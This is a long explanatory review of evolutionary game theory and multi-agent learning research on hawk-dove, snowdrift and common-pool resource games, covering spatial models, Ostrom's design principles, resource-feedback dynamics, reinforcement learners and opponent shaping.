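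In one snowdrift game in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009), populations ended in full defection when every agent copied by chance, and also when every agent always copied its best neighbour. Many mixtures of the two rules led to almost full cooperation. The agents that copied by chance made the front between cooperators and defectors irregular, and defectors that always copied their best neighbour then switched to cooperation at the irregular spots. An irregular front can therefore help either side, depending on how the agents next to it choose whom to copy.

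Agents might also work out their best move instead of copying anyone. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues had each agent on a 100-by-100 grid choose the move that would give it the highest payoff if its neighbours didn't change theirs. In hawk-dove with V/C = 1/2, that means playing hawk when more than half the neighbours are doves. Cooperation persisted at every level of temptation. When the ratio equivalent to V/C was 0.2, about 70% of agents cooperated, and at 0.8 about 30% did, compared with 80% and 20% in a mixed population.

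That doesn't refute the 2004 result, because copying a successful neighbour models evolution over generations, while choosing a best reply models a decision that an agent can make immediately.

### Retaliators on a grid

Neighbours also change the prospects of agents that fight back. *Extension to any number of strategies*, a textbook chapter by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), uses the running example's payoffs for a game between hawks, doves and Retaliators. Retaliators hit back within the contest, so a hawk never gets an unopposed first round against them. Hawks can't invade a population of Retaliators and doves if more than a third of it is Retaliators.

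Doves do better than retaliators wherever there are hawks. The only evolutionarily stable outcome is half hawks and half doves. When agents met at random and occasionally changed strategy by accident, retaliators tended to disappear, even from a population that started with only retaliators.

On a grid where agents copied their best-scoring neighbour, Retaliators took over about half the population. With accidental changes at 5%, more hawks appeared. This hurt Retaliators more than doves, but Retaliators were still the most common strategy.

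Izquierdo and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Neighbours face similar situations and tend to end up with the same strategy, so a strategy's success depends on how well its clusters resist invasion. Hawks and doves easily invade each other's clusters. A cluster of Retaliators resists hawks, and doves gain nothing by entering it. In a mixed population, doves everywhere benefit from the protection Retaliators provide, but on a grid a patch of doves has no Retaliators to protect it when a hawk arrives.

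This is the most encouraging result for reciprocity among the spatial models, but it may depend on agents copying their most successful neighbour, given what Roca and colleagues found.

### Moving to a better place

Unlike the agents on these grids, the hawks and doves in *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (Yao, Xu and Cooney, 2025) can move between neighboring patches in a row. Each agent plays against everyone in its own patch. Payoffs determine births and deaths, and crowding raises the death rate, so a patch with a higher average payoff supports more agents.

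When agents moved at random and hawks moved faster than doves, the population separated into patches with different densities of hawks and doves. The total population and the average payoff rose as hawks became more mobile. When agents instead moved towards higher payoffs, the population and the average payoff fell in the agent-based simulations. Patterns formed when doves were better than hawks at finding patches with high payoffs, and the population was then worse off than if it had stayed well mixed. Each agent moves to where its own payoff is higher, regardless of how its arrival affects the payoffs of the agents already there.

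Yao and colleagues also wrote the model as differential equations, which gave a less clear answer. When hawks and doves spread at the same random rate, movement towards payoffs could make the equations produce infinitely fine patterns, which no real population could form. The evidence for the fall in payoffs therefore comes mainly from the agent-based version.

### Sharing among strangers

Retaliation requires agents to recognise who attacked them, or at least to respond during the fight. An agent-based simulation tested whether doves could prevail among strangers who could do neither. It placed 100 agents along a line, starting with roughly equal numbers of hawks, doves and agents following the bourgeois rule, which treated the finder of a resource as its owner. Whenever a resource appeared, the nearest of several randomly chosen agents found it and another random agent intruded. Agents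 copied the strategy of the richest agent in a random sample.

When resources were spread evenly and had no diminishing returns, hawks took over, as usual, if the resource was worth more than the losses from a fight, and bourgeois agents took over otherwise.

Doves prevailed for a while when resources appeared near the centre of the line and returns diminished steeply. In one run, an agent that collected ten times as much as another was only about 1.26 times better off before its injuries were subtracted. The agent closest to the centre found most of the resources and met one intruder after another. Extra resources were worth little to it, but injuries counted in full, so it did best by sharing. Others then copied it.

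Doves were in the majority from about turn 3,000 to turn 14,000. Bourgeois agents then took over and stayed dominant until the run ended at turn 100,000. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything, rose from 0.11 to 0.79. Across 1,000 runs with random settings, the average number of doves fell from 39 after 1,000 turns to about 5 after 100,000, by which time 92 agents were bourgeois.

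While hawks were common, a bourgeois agent at the centre constantly had to fight them over what it found. Once doves had replaced the hawks, it could keep everything and rarely had to fight. Most of the agents that copied it were far from the centre and got little. The rule's success depended largely on the position of the agent using it, so the outcome might be different if agents learned in another way.

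### When the payoffs evolve too

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs change along with strategies, whereas payoffs have stayed fixed so far in this section. They simulated populations of 100 players in an endlessly repeated donation game, where B is the benefit a cooperator gives and C is what the cooperator loses by giving it, not the loss from a fight. Each strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

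Stewart and Plotkin started populations with a benefit of B = 3 and a cost of C = 1, and cooperative strategies soon became common. They then allowed mutations that raised or lowered both together, with B changing by 1.25 for every change of 1 in C. In a cooperating population, a mutation that raises both is an advantage because it increases B − C. But it also increases the temptation to defect faster than the reward for cooperating.

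| C | B | Reward for cooperating (B − C) | Temptation relative to reward | Most forgiveness a cooperator can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 7 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 33% |

The last column applies their conditions to generous tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift, which needs B to be more than twice C, fails once C passes about 2.3. As the stakes rise, fewer cooperative strategies can resist every mutant, and more defecting ones can. Mutation keeps moving the population between strategies, and eventually the population spends most of its time defecting. Average payoffs often fell even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than ever.

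Something similar happens in single-round hawk-dove if the value of the resource (V) rises while the harm from fighting (C) stays the same. When C = 4, raising V from 2 to 3 lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.375, because the share of hawks grows from half to three-quarters.

The collapse depends on which mutations are possible. Cooperation survived when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It even increased when costs rose faster than benefits and each mutation affected only the player that carried it, although cooperating then became less rewarding. Stewart and Plotkin point to marine bacteria that share molecules for collecting iron. A mutation that improves uptake raises both the benefit and the metabolic cost, and defectors are common in those populations. This fits the model but could also have other explanations.

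In a further simulation, players could evolve to recover part of the benefit they would otherwise lose by cooperating with a defector. Cooperation collapsed as before. The few remaining cooperators then began to recover more, until cooperating with a defector gave a higher payoff than mutual defection, which made the game a snowdrift game. From then on, strategies that take turns cooperating and defecting dominated. When a lone cooperator recovers the full benefit, two players that take turns average B − C/2 each per round, compared with B − C if both always cooperate, so returning to steady cooperation would lower their payoffs.

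## What changes when many agents draw on a pool that regrows?

In most of the models so far, the resource is back at full value in the next round, however the agents treated it in the last one. Fish stocks, pastures and groundwater, however, are common pools. Many agents draw on them, and they regrow from what the agents leave, so what is taken today changes how much there is tomorrow. Retaliation also works differently, because an agent that answers greed by taking more shrinks the pool for everybody, including the agents that held back.

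### Five agents and one pool

Suppose five agents share a pool of 100 units. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 100. If each takes 10, they leave 50 and the pool is full again. Restraint here means taking no more than that sustainable share.

Now one agent takes 20 every round. If the other four stay at 10, the pool falls to 80, then to 40, and in the third round the agents want 60 units and empty it. If the four copy that agent from the second round on, they want 100 units in total when the pool holds only 80, and it is empty a round earlier. If the four know in advance that one agent will take 20, and they take 7.5 each from the start, the total is 50 again and the pool survives.

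The table gives each agent's expected total at δ = 0.9, assuming that when the agents together want more than is left, they divide it in proportion to what each wants. If all five hold back, each expects 100.

| What the other four do | Greedy agent's total | Total for each of the four | Pool runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 | 48.8 | 24.4 | round 3 |
| Copy the 20 | 34.4 | 24.4 | round 2 |
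| Cut to 7.5 | 200 | 75 | never |

By cutting back, the four earn three times what they would get otherwise, and the greedy agent earns twice what it would have earned through restraint. The payoffs have the order of hawk-dove: T = 200 for the agent that takes while the others yield, R = 100 for mutual restraint, S = 75 for yielding, and less than 50 for everyone if neither side gives way. The four do best to yield if the greedy agent will take 20 whatever happens, and the greedy agent does best to hold back if the four will never yield, so the side that can commit itself first gets its way, as in chicken.

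Each of the four agents also makes this choice alone. If three of them cut to 7.5 and the fourth stays at 10, the pool runs out in round five and the fourth expects 37.5 instead of 75. The fourth would do better if the other three made up the difference by cutting to 6.67, so the four can end up in a second contest over who cuts back more.

The longer the four wait to yield, the more they have to give up. Once the pool has dropped to 80, cutting to 7.5 each no longer saves it, because taking 50 units leaves 30 and the pool keeps shrinking. The four would have to take only 2.5 each for one round to refill the pool before they could go back up to 7.5.

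### Retaliation without a target

When one agent answers a hawk with hawk in the two-agent game, only those two lose. In the pool, an agent that takes 10 extra units in retaliation makes the next round's pool 20 units smaller. If the five agents split that loss evenly, each loses 4 units, including the retaliator, which has already gained 10. The three agents that did nothing lose 12 between them. They may not be able to tell the retaliator from a second greedy agent, and if they copy what they see, they will retaliate against it as well.

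The threat of copying also does little to deter a greedy agent that understands the payoffs, because the other agents do better by cutting back. At δ = 0.9, four agents that have just seen another agent take 20 can get 16 each by copying it, and then nothing. If they cut back instead, they can expect about 70 each from that point on.

Between two agents, a harsher rule solved this problem by making the offender yield forever. The other four agents could try this by taking 12.5 units each and leaving the offender nothing. But an offender that keeps fighting in hawk-dove gets −1 a round, while one that takes 20 units from the pool keeps them. The offender does better by emptying the pool than by yielding for good, so the rule needs something besides the pool to enforce it.

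Research on larger groups supports this. Barfuss et al., in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, write that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many, mostly anonymous participants. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* tested group versions of tit-for-tat, which respond to how many of the others cooperated. In those simulations, the success of these strategies depended critically on group size, and evolution was similar to that in the two-player prisoner's dilemma only when groups were smaller.

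### Hardin's herdsmen

The best-known argument that common pools end in ruin comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from his 1968 essay in Science, he describes a pasture open to all, a scenario he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of −1 because all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

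The same arithmetic applies to a single round in the five-agent pool. An agent that takes 10 extra units leaves the next round's pool 20 units smaller, and its share of that loss is 4 units.

In a group this small, the argument for taking 20 instead of 10 is weaker over many rounds, because the shortfall doubles every round and the greedy agent shares in the loss. Even if nobody responds, taking 20 is better only when δ is below about 0.77, that is, when the agents can expect to meet for about four rounds or fewer. If the other four agents copy the greedy one, the threshold drops to about 0.68. Copying therefore deters greed slightly more than the shrinking pool does alone, and it does so by destroying the pool sooner.

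In a large group, Hardin is right. If 100 agents share a pool with a sustainable share of half a unit each, and one of them takes a whole unit each round, the pool falls to 99, 97, 93, 85, 69 and 37, then runs out in the seventh round. At δ = 0.9, the greedy agent expects 5.07 units, compared with 5 from restraint, so it gains slightly by ruining the pool for the other 99.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) proposes "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" as the remedy. For crowded national parks, it lists the options as selling them or allocating entry by auction, merit, lottery, or first come, first served. Hardin thought all of these were objectionable but that people still had to choose one. First come, first served is close to the bourgeois rule.

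### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to each other and have no rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who do have rules, such as farmers who share irrigation systems and villagers who share forests. In laboratory experiments, she and her colleagues found that isolated, anonymous people took too much from a common pool, and that just letting them talk reduced the overharvesting.

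She drew a set of design principles from groups whose arrangements had lasted. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them. Clear boundaries define the resource and who may use it. The rules on what users may take fit local conditions and what users must contribute. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them. Users who break a rule are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

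A sanction can target the agent that took too much, which copying can't. Suppose a monitor sees one of the five agents take 20 and makes it put 10 back. The pool then stands at 50 and regrows to 100, so the other four lose nothing. Like generous tit-for-tat, a mild first penalty allows for mistakes, so one excessive harvest need not set off repeated retaliation.

Monitoring takes time and effort, though, and everyone who shares the pool benefits from it, including those who don't help. Doves in a mixed population likewise benefit when tit-for-tat agents retaliate, without retaliating themselves. Monitoring still takes work when users do it, but it may be more effective. *Popular information*, a Nobel Prize summary of Ostrom's work, reports that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders carry them out, and that users are more likely to break rules that outsiders impose.

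Ostrom's cases show that a commons doesn't have to end in ruin. They are weaker evidence about how often groups succeed, because they come from institutions that lasted, and we can't tell from them how many others adopted similar rules and failed.

People can also target their retaliation at individuals without a formal institution. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had groups averaging 39 people play a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. After each round, every player also played a prisoner's dilemma with their two nearest neighbours on a ring. Players cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the fund, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours defected against them. Because the punishment took place in a separate game, it didn't damage the fund. This requires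 neighbours who can see each other's contributions and have other dealings in which they can withhold cooperation.

### When the pool changes what pays

The five agents so far have followed fixed plans while the pool changed around them. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, let behaviour and the resource change together. They added the state of the resource, n, to the replicator dynamics. It runs from 0 when the resource is depleted to 1 when it is full. As n rises, the payoffs shift gradually from one set to another. If x is the share of restrained agents, n changes at the rate

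n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ compares how fast restrained agents restore the resource with how fast greedy ones degrade it. At θ = 2, the resource recovers whenever more than a third of the agents hold back.

In the paper's opening example, when the resource is full, the payoffs are those of Axelrod's tournaments, so greed is always the better move. When the resource is depleted, the payoffs are reversed, and restraint is always better. Restrained agents therefore do best and spread while the resource is depleted, which lets it recover. Greedy agents then earn more and take over, the resource runs down, and the cycle starts again.

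Weitz and colleagues then kept greed as the better move when the resource is full and tried every ordering of the payoffs when it is depleted. The table shows where the population and the resource end up in each case.

| Best reply to restraint when depleted | Best reply to greed when depleted | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | steady partial restraint, or cycles |
| Greed | Restraint | steady partial restraint, or a depleted resource with some restrained agents |
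| Restraint | Greed | exhaustion, everyone greedy |
| Greed | Greed | exhaustion, everyone greedy |

Agents can therefore avoid exhausting the resource only if each still does better by holding back when the resource is nearly gone and the others are greedy. In payoff terms, this is S > P, the same condition that separates hawk-dove from the prisoner's dilemma. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the resource recovers.

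When restraint is the best reply to both moves in a depleted state, the outcome depends on the size of the incentives. With a subscript 1 for payoffs at a full resource and 0 for a depleted one, the system cycles if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

The right-hand side is large when an agent surrounded by greedy ones gains a lot by holding back in a depleted state, which lets restraint return while it is still rare. In one of the paper's examples, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.17, and the swings grow, with the system spending longer and longer near each extreme. In another, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.63, and the swings die out. In the opening example, both sides are 0.5, and the cycles keep their initial size.

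The hawk-dove case is in the table's second row. A depleted resource with the payoffs of the running example ends up with half hawks and half doves. Whether it recovers depends on whether those doves restore it faster than the hawks degrade it, which works out as

θ > V/(C − V).

With V = 2 and C = 4, half the agents are doves, but the resource stays depleted unless θ is above 1. At C = 20, nine in ten agents are doves, and θ only has to exceed 1/9.

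As the resource recovers, restraint declines because some doves gain an incentive to play hawk. At θ = 2 the population settles at one-third doves, down from half. A resource that has Axelrod's payoffs when full stabilises at only a fifth of its maximum. Counting restrained agents would therefore mislead a manager, because there are more of them when the resource is depleted.

These results assume that the resource can recover from almost nothing. A fish stock may not, and the five-agent pool can't once the agents have emptied it. The first deep trough of a cycle could permanently deplete a resource like that.

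Later models disagree about whether it matters how fast the resource responds relative to behaviour. For Weitz and colleagues, this speed doesn't change the kind of outcome. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) studied resources that grow by themselves, decay or have tipping points, and found that relative speed does matter, as do the incentives for individuals to lead or follow a change in behaviour. In *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024), where agents play the prisoner's dilemma over resources that vary from place to place, fast enough renewal turns cycles into a steady state. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), faster feedback made the resource swing more widely, while the level of cooperation varied about as much as before. That model cycled between the extremes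 when cooperation did little to improve the environment.

The agents in the 2016 model don't remember each other, so none of them can play tit-for-tat. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on games in which feedback between players' past actions and their environment can reinforce cooperation. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) studies agents that adapt to their own past interactions while the environment changes.

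### Always cooperating or copying

If some users of a shared resource are programs, their designers can choose whether the programs always hold back or do so only when others do. Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated both designs in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*.

The simulated humans play a public goods game in groups of five. Each player either contributes 1 token or keeps it, the total is multiplied by r, and all five split the result equally. With r = 5 and three contributors, the fund is worth 15 and everyone gets 3. A contributor gets back only r/5 of its own token, so for any r between 1 and 5, each player does best by keeping the token although the group does best if everyone contributes. Unlike the regrowing pools in experiments with learning agents and language models, this fund starts from zero in every game.

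Each of the 1,024 players in the population had only one trait, its probability of contributing. Players with higher scores had more offspring. Hintze and Adami ran each condition 100 times, for 10,000 generations per run. They then replaced a fraction ρ of each player's four neighbours with AI agents and tried three policies.

Under the first policy, the AI agents always contributed. This raised total contributions but didn't change the players' own behaviour. Contributing still evolved among the players only once r reached about 5, because the agents' tokens benefit contributors and free riders equally, so a player still gets back only r/5 of its own contribution.

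Letting players control the agents worked no better. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own tokens.

Under the third policy, each agent contributed with the same probability as the player at the centre of the group. A player that contributes then brings 4ρ other tokens with it on average, so contributing is worthwhile when

r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls from 5 to 1.67 if half the neighbours are copying agents, and to 1 if all of them are, which removes the dilemma. The simulations matched the formula. In *Can an AI agent make you play nice?* (2024), Adami describes the copying as a form of tit-for-tat.

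An agent that always contributes is a permanent dove: it makes the group richer but doesn't make restraint more attractive to the others. In a regrowing pool, unconditional restraint can even make restraint less attractive to others, if it means cutting your own take by however much keeps the pool alive. By cutting to 7.5, the four agents double the greedy agent's income. An agent's restraint encourages others to hold back only if they would lose the benefit of it by being greedy.

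However, the model makes copying look easier than it would be in a real group. The agents copy without error or delay, and their contributions don't reduce the player's score. More importantly, every agent copies the central player, and only that player's score counts in the game. When an agent withholds its token from a free rider, the other humans in the group lose too, but the model avoids this problem of untargeted retaliation by leaving out their losses.

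Suppose instead that a group has four humans and one agent, and the agent contributes with a probability equal to the humans' average. Each human then influences only a quarter of the agent's contribution, and the threshold falls from 5 to 4, whereas the formula above gives a threshold of 2.5 for one agent.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* also gives a reason for caution about tit-for-tat in groups. In its experiment, 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, some of them alongside bots. The most effective bots intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation in those groups rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. These bots did better than bots that played tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player responds to a free rider by withholding its own contribution, which hurts everyone who shares the fund, whereas breaking a tie can single out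 the free rider.

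## What do agents that learn by trial and error do?

In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't inherit its strategy or copy it from a neighbour. It changes its own behaviour in response to the rewards it gets. One common method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards

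reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next situation),

where γ is the weight it puts on the future, much like δ. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one in case a neglected action has become better. A deep Q-network stores these estimates in a neural network, so the agent can learn from images of its surroundings.

A single Q-learner in a simple, unchanging world will find the best behaviour if it explores long enough. That guarantee doesn't hold when two agents learn at once. Each treats the other as part of its surroundings, which change whenever the other learns, so by the time an agent has worked out the best reply to its partner's behaviour, the partner may be behaving differently.

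### Why one learner becomes the hawk

Suppose two learners, A and B, play the running example without remembering earlier rounds. A plays hawk with probability p and B with probability q. A's average gain from playing hawk instead of dove is 1 − 2q points, and B's is 1 − 2p. Each agent plays hawk more often when its gain is positive and less often when it is negative.

If A plays hawk 55% of the time and B 45%, playing hawk earns A 0.1 points more than playing dove and earns B 0.1 points less. A learns to play hawk more often, which gives B more reason to yield, and that gives A more reason to play hawk. If both start at 60%, hawk is the worse move for both, so they both play it less, but any small difference between them grows in the same way. Eventually one agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove.

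A large population can settle with half its agents playing hawk because each agent meets a random opponent, but two agents learning against each other can't stay at that even mix because each adapts to its specific opponent.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) found the same split in a game of chicken with T = 40, R = 30, S = 0 and P = −30. One learner ended up always driving straight and the other always swerving, and small differences in their starting parameters decided which one drove straight. They averaged 20 points, when both could have had 30 by swerving. The agents could have reciprocated by basing their moves on a prediction of what the other would do, but they didn't learn to. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same learners always defected. Hawk-dove is safer for such learners because each does better to yield than to keep fighting, but one ends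 up dominating the other instead of sharing.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) reports the hawk-dove split in a task where no moves were labelled "hawk" or "dove". Two deep Q-networks controlled agents on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one, either facing the other agent or crossing its path at a right angle. It got a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame it took.

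One agent learned to go straight to its target, and the other learned to give way. The second agent stepped aside first when the two faced each other and waited when their paths crossed at a right angle. Both layouts were symmetrical, so the agents could have shared the work of avoiding each other. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

Reddi and Vinnicombe compare the payoffs to hawk-dove, but they give only three values: the highest for going straight while the other agent avoids, a lower one for avoiding, and the lowest for a collision. An agent that avoids gets the same payoff whatever the other does, so R equals S. In hawk-dove, R is higher than S, so two doves gain from each other's restraint. Without that gain, the agents had no reason to learn to share the detour. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many training runs ended this way.

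### Scarce apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied aggression between learners in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They wanted agents to learn how to cooperate or defect, as well as whether to. In their game Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself.

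Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps, each with its own deep Q-network. They varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit, then measured how often the agents fired. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to attack when apples were scarce.

Longer removals from the game also made the agents more aggressive. In hawk-dove, making fights more harmful reduces the number of hawks. In Gathering, however, a longer removal not only hurts the victim more but also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples.

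In Gathering, agents that put more weight on the future also attacked more. Patience supports restraint in repeated hawk-dove, but in Gathering an attacker spends time aiming and collects the apples afterwards, so attacking is more worthwhile to agents that value later rewards. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents had no reason to attack.

To find out which game the agents were playing, Leibo and colleagues matched policies trained with plentiful apples against policies trained with scarce ones and recorded the scores. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns knocking each other out, so each got some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got any. An attacked agent lost only time, so fighting back was worth it.

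In Gathering, a game where agents pick apples and can attack rivals, agents with larger neural networks attacked more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves hunt prey, cooperating was the harder skill to learn, and larger networks made the wolves cooperate more. A table of payoffs doesn't show how hard each behavior is to learn.

### How learners emptied a commons and then kept it going

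*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a game for 12 learners in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, unlike in Gathering, where they always grow back. An empty spot with more than four apples within two squares has a 10% chance per step of producing a new one. With one or two, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero until the game restarts after about 1,000 steps. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps.

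A single learner alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve together went through three phases:

- For about the first 900 games, they wandered and picked whatever they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and they learned not to bother with the beam.
- They then became so good at finding apples that the stock ran out about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random.
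- From about game 1,500, they learned to remove rivals, at first only when apples were very scarce and later in times of plenty. The harvest recovered and slightly passed its original level.

The apples lasted because some agents were out of the game at any moment, not because any agent learned to take less to preserve the supply. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents used to remove each other temporarily, the agents often emptied the map of apples before the episode ended.

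In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the rest emptied most of the remaining map. This fits Hardin's argument, since an agent that controls a patch bears the full loss from overharvesting it. But this arrangement depends on force and doesn't help the agents outside the territory.

When all 12 agents could fire again, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to guard and incomes less equal. On one map where some areas were richer than others, the first agent to learn to guard its territory stayed ahead of the rest.

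The recovery also didn't produce the best result for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared agents trained to use the beam with agents trained without it. Late in training, each of the 12 agents would earn more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the average harvest was highest when seven of them didn't use it.

*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) proposes a gentler way to keep harvesters apart. All agents see the same arbitrary signal and can learn to use it to take turns harvesting. The signal works like the traffic light in the theory of correlated equilibrium, except that the agents have to learn for themselves what its values mean.

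Learners can also spread themselves across resources without attacking each other. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, simulated 301 agents that repeatedly chose between two resources, with only those at the less crowded one winning. Q-learners split more evenly between the resources than agents choosing at random. But this measure counts only how many agents pick each resource, so it can't show whether the same agents keep winning.

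### Fair on average without taking turns

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tracked which agents win and when. In their Honey-Jar Game, n agents start two steps from a jar, and in each round every agent either takes a step or waits. The episode ends when any agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, 100/n in one version, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. The group does best when agents take turns arriving alone over many episodes.

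The usual fairness measure divides the lowest total payoff by the highest. If one of two agents wins 500 times in a row and the other wins the next 500, their fairness is a perfect 1, although they took turns only once. The measure also leaves out agents that never earn anything, so shutting an agent out completely doesn't lower the score.

Papadopoulos and colleagues instead look at every run of n consecutive episodes. Under what they call perfect alternation, each agent wins exactly once in every such run. Their main score for a run is

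(f/τ)² × (average share of rivals that stay away),

where f is the number of different agents that arrive at least once and τ is the total number of arrivals. Repeat wins raise τ without raising f, and ties lower both factors. The final score is the average over all runs. It is 1 for perfect alternation, while the two agents with 500 wins each would score about 0.25.

Agents that step or wait at random served as a baseline for the learners, because chance alone spreads wins around. Two random agents had a fairness of 0.97 and collected 82% of the available reward, which could easily be mistaken for successful coordination. Their alternation score was 0.486, close to the 0.481 expected by chance.

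The table shows the alternation scores for Q-learners that could remember who won the previous episode. The last column follows from the formula, which gives 1/n² when the same agent wins every time.

| Number of agents | Random agents | Q-learners | Same agent always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
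| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

The learners did worse than chance at every group size, and groups of two or three were closer to permanent dominance than to random play. Groups of five still had a payoff fairness of about 0.96. Alternation improved early in training, while the agents were exploring, then fell as they settled into habits. According to the abstract, learners fell below chance on all six versions of the score, but in the results, one secondary score was 5% to 7% above chance for ten agents with memory.

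Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested learners that saw only the agents' current positions. These did even worse in large groups, but they had no way to take turns across episodes. Every episode starts from the same positions, so a fixed rule based only on positions produces the same result each time. The paper says that such agents could represent a rule for taking turns, which seems to be a mistake. Agents that remember the last winner can represent such a rule, but they still failed to take turns.

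The payoffs may be part of the reason. With two agents, an agent gets 0 from a collision, the same as from yielding. This is the borderline case where C equals V, so an agent never does worse by rushing for the jar than by yielding. If colliding were worse than yielding, one agent would probably learn to yield, as in the crossing-paths study. Collisions would then be rarer, but the alternation score might fall further, because a pair in which one agent always yields scores only 0.25.

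The experiments also used one set of learning parameters and mostly one simple algorithm. A deep Q-network did about as badly in a test with three agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues present their results as a documented failure of independent learners and leave open whether more sophisticated learners would take turns.

### Taking the other agent's learning into account

All of these learners treat the other agents as part of the environment. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) for agents that try to influence what the others learn, an approach called opponent shaping.

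An ordinary learner asks how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its payoff if the other agent stayed as it is. A LOLA learner first predicts the other's next learning step, then asks how the change would affect its payoff after that step. If A's payoff is V(p, q), A adjusts p to increase

V(p, q + η × B's gain from playing hawk),

where η is the size of the step that A expects B to take. B's gain depends on p, so A can steer B by changing its own behaviour.

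In the running example, B's gain from playing hawk is 1 − 2p. Working through the algebra, A's incentive to play hawk changes from 1 − 2q to

1 − 2q + 8ηp.

The added term is never negative, so looking ahead can only make A more aggressive. A predicts that B will respond to its aggression by backing down, as an ordinary learner would. But if B is also a LOLA learner, it predicts the same of A. With η = 1/4, two LOLA learners that start close to an even mix of hawk and dove both become permanent hawks, because each keeps predicting that the other will start to yield.

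Experiments show the same problem. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) compared several learning methods in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The game of chicken uses the payoffs of the running example, but with C raised to 200 and one point subtracted from every payoff, so each agent gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash.

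| Pair of learners | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.98 each | 0 each |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | −1.30 and −1.52 | 0.94 and −0.97 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.09 each | −85.96 each |

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) nearly restores cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a LOLA learner forces ordinary learners to yield, but two LOLA learners usually crash.

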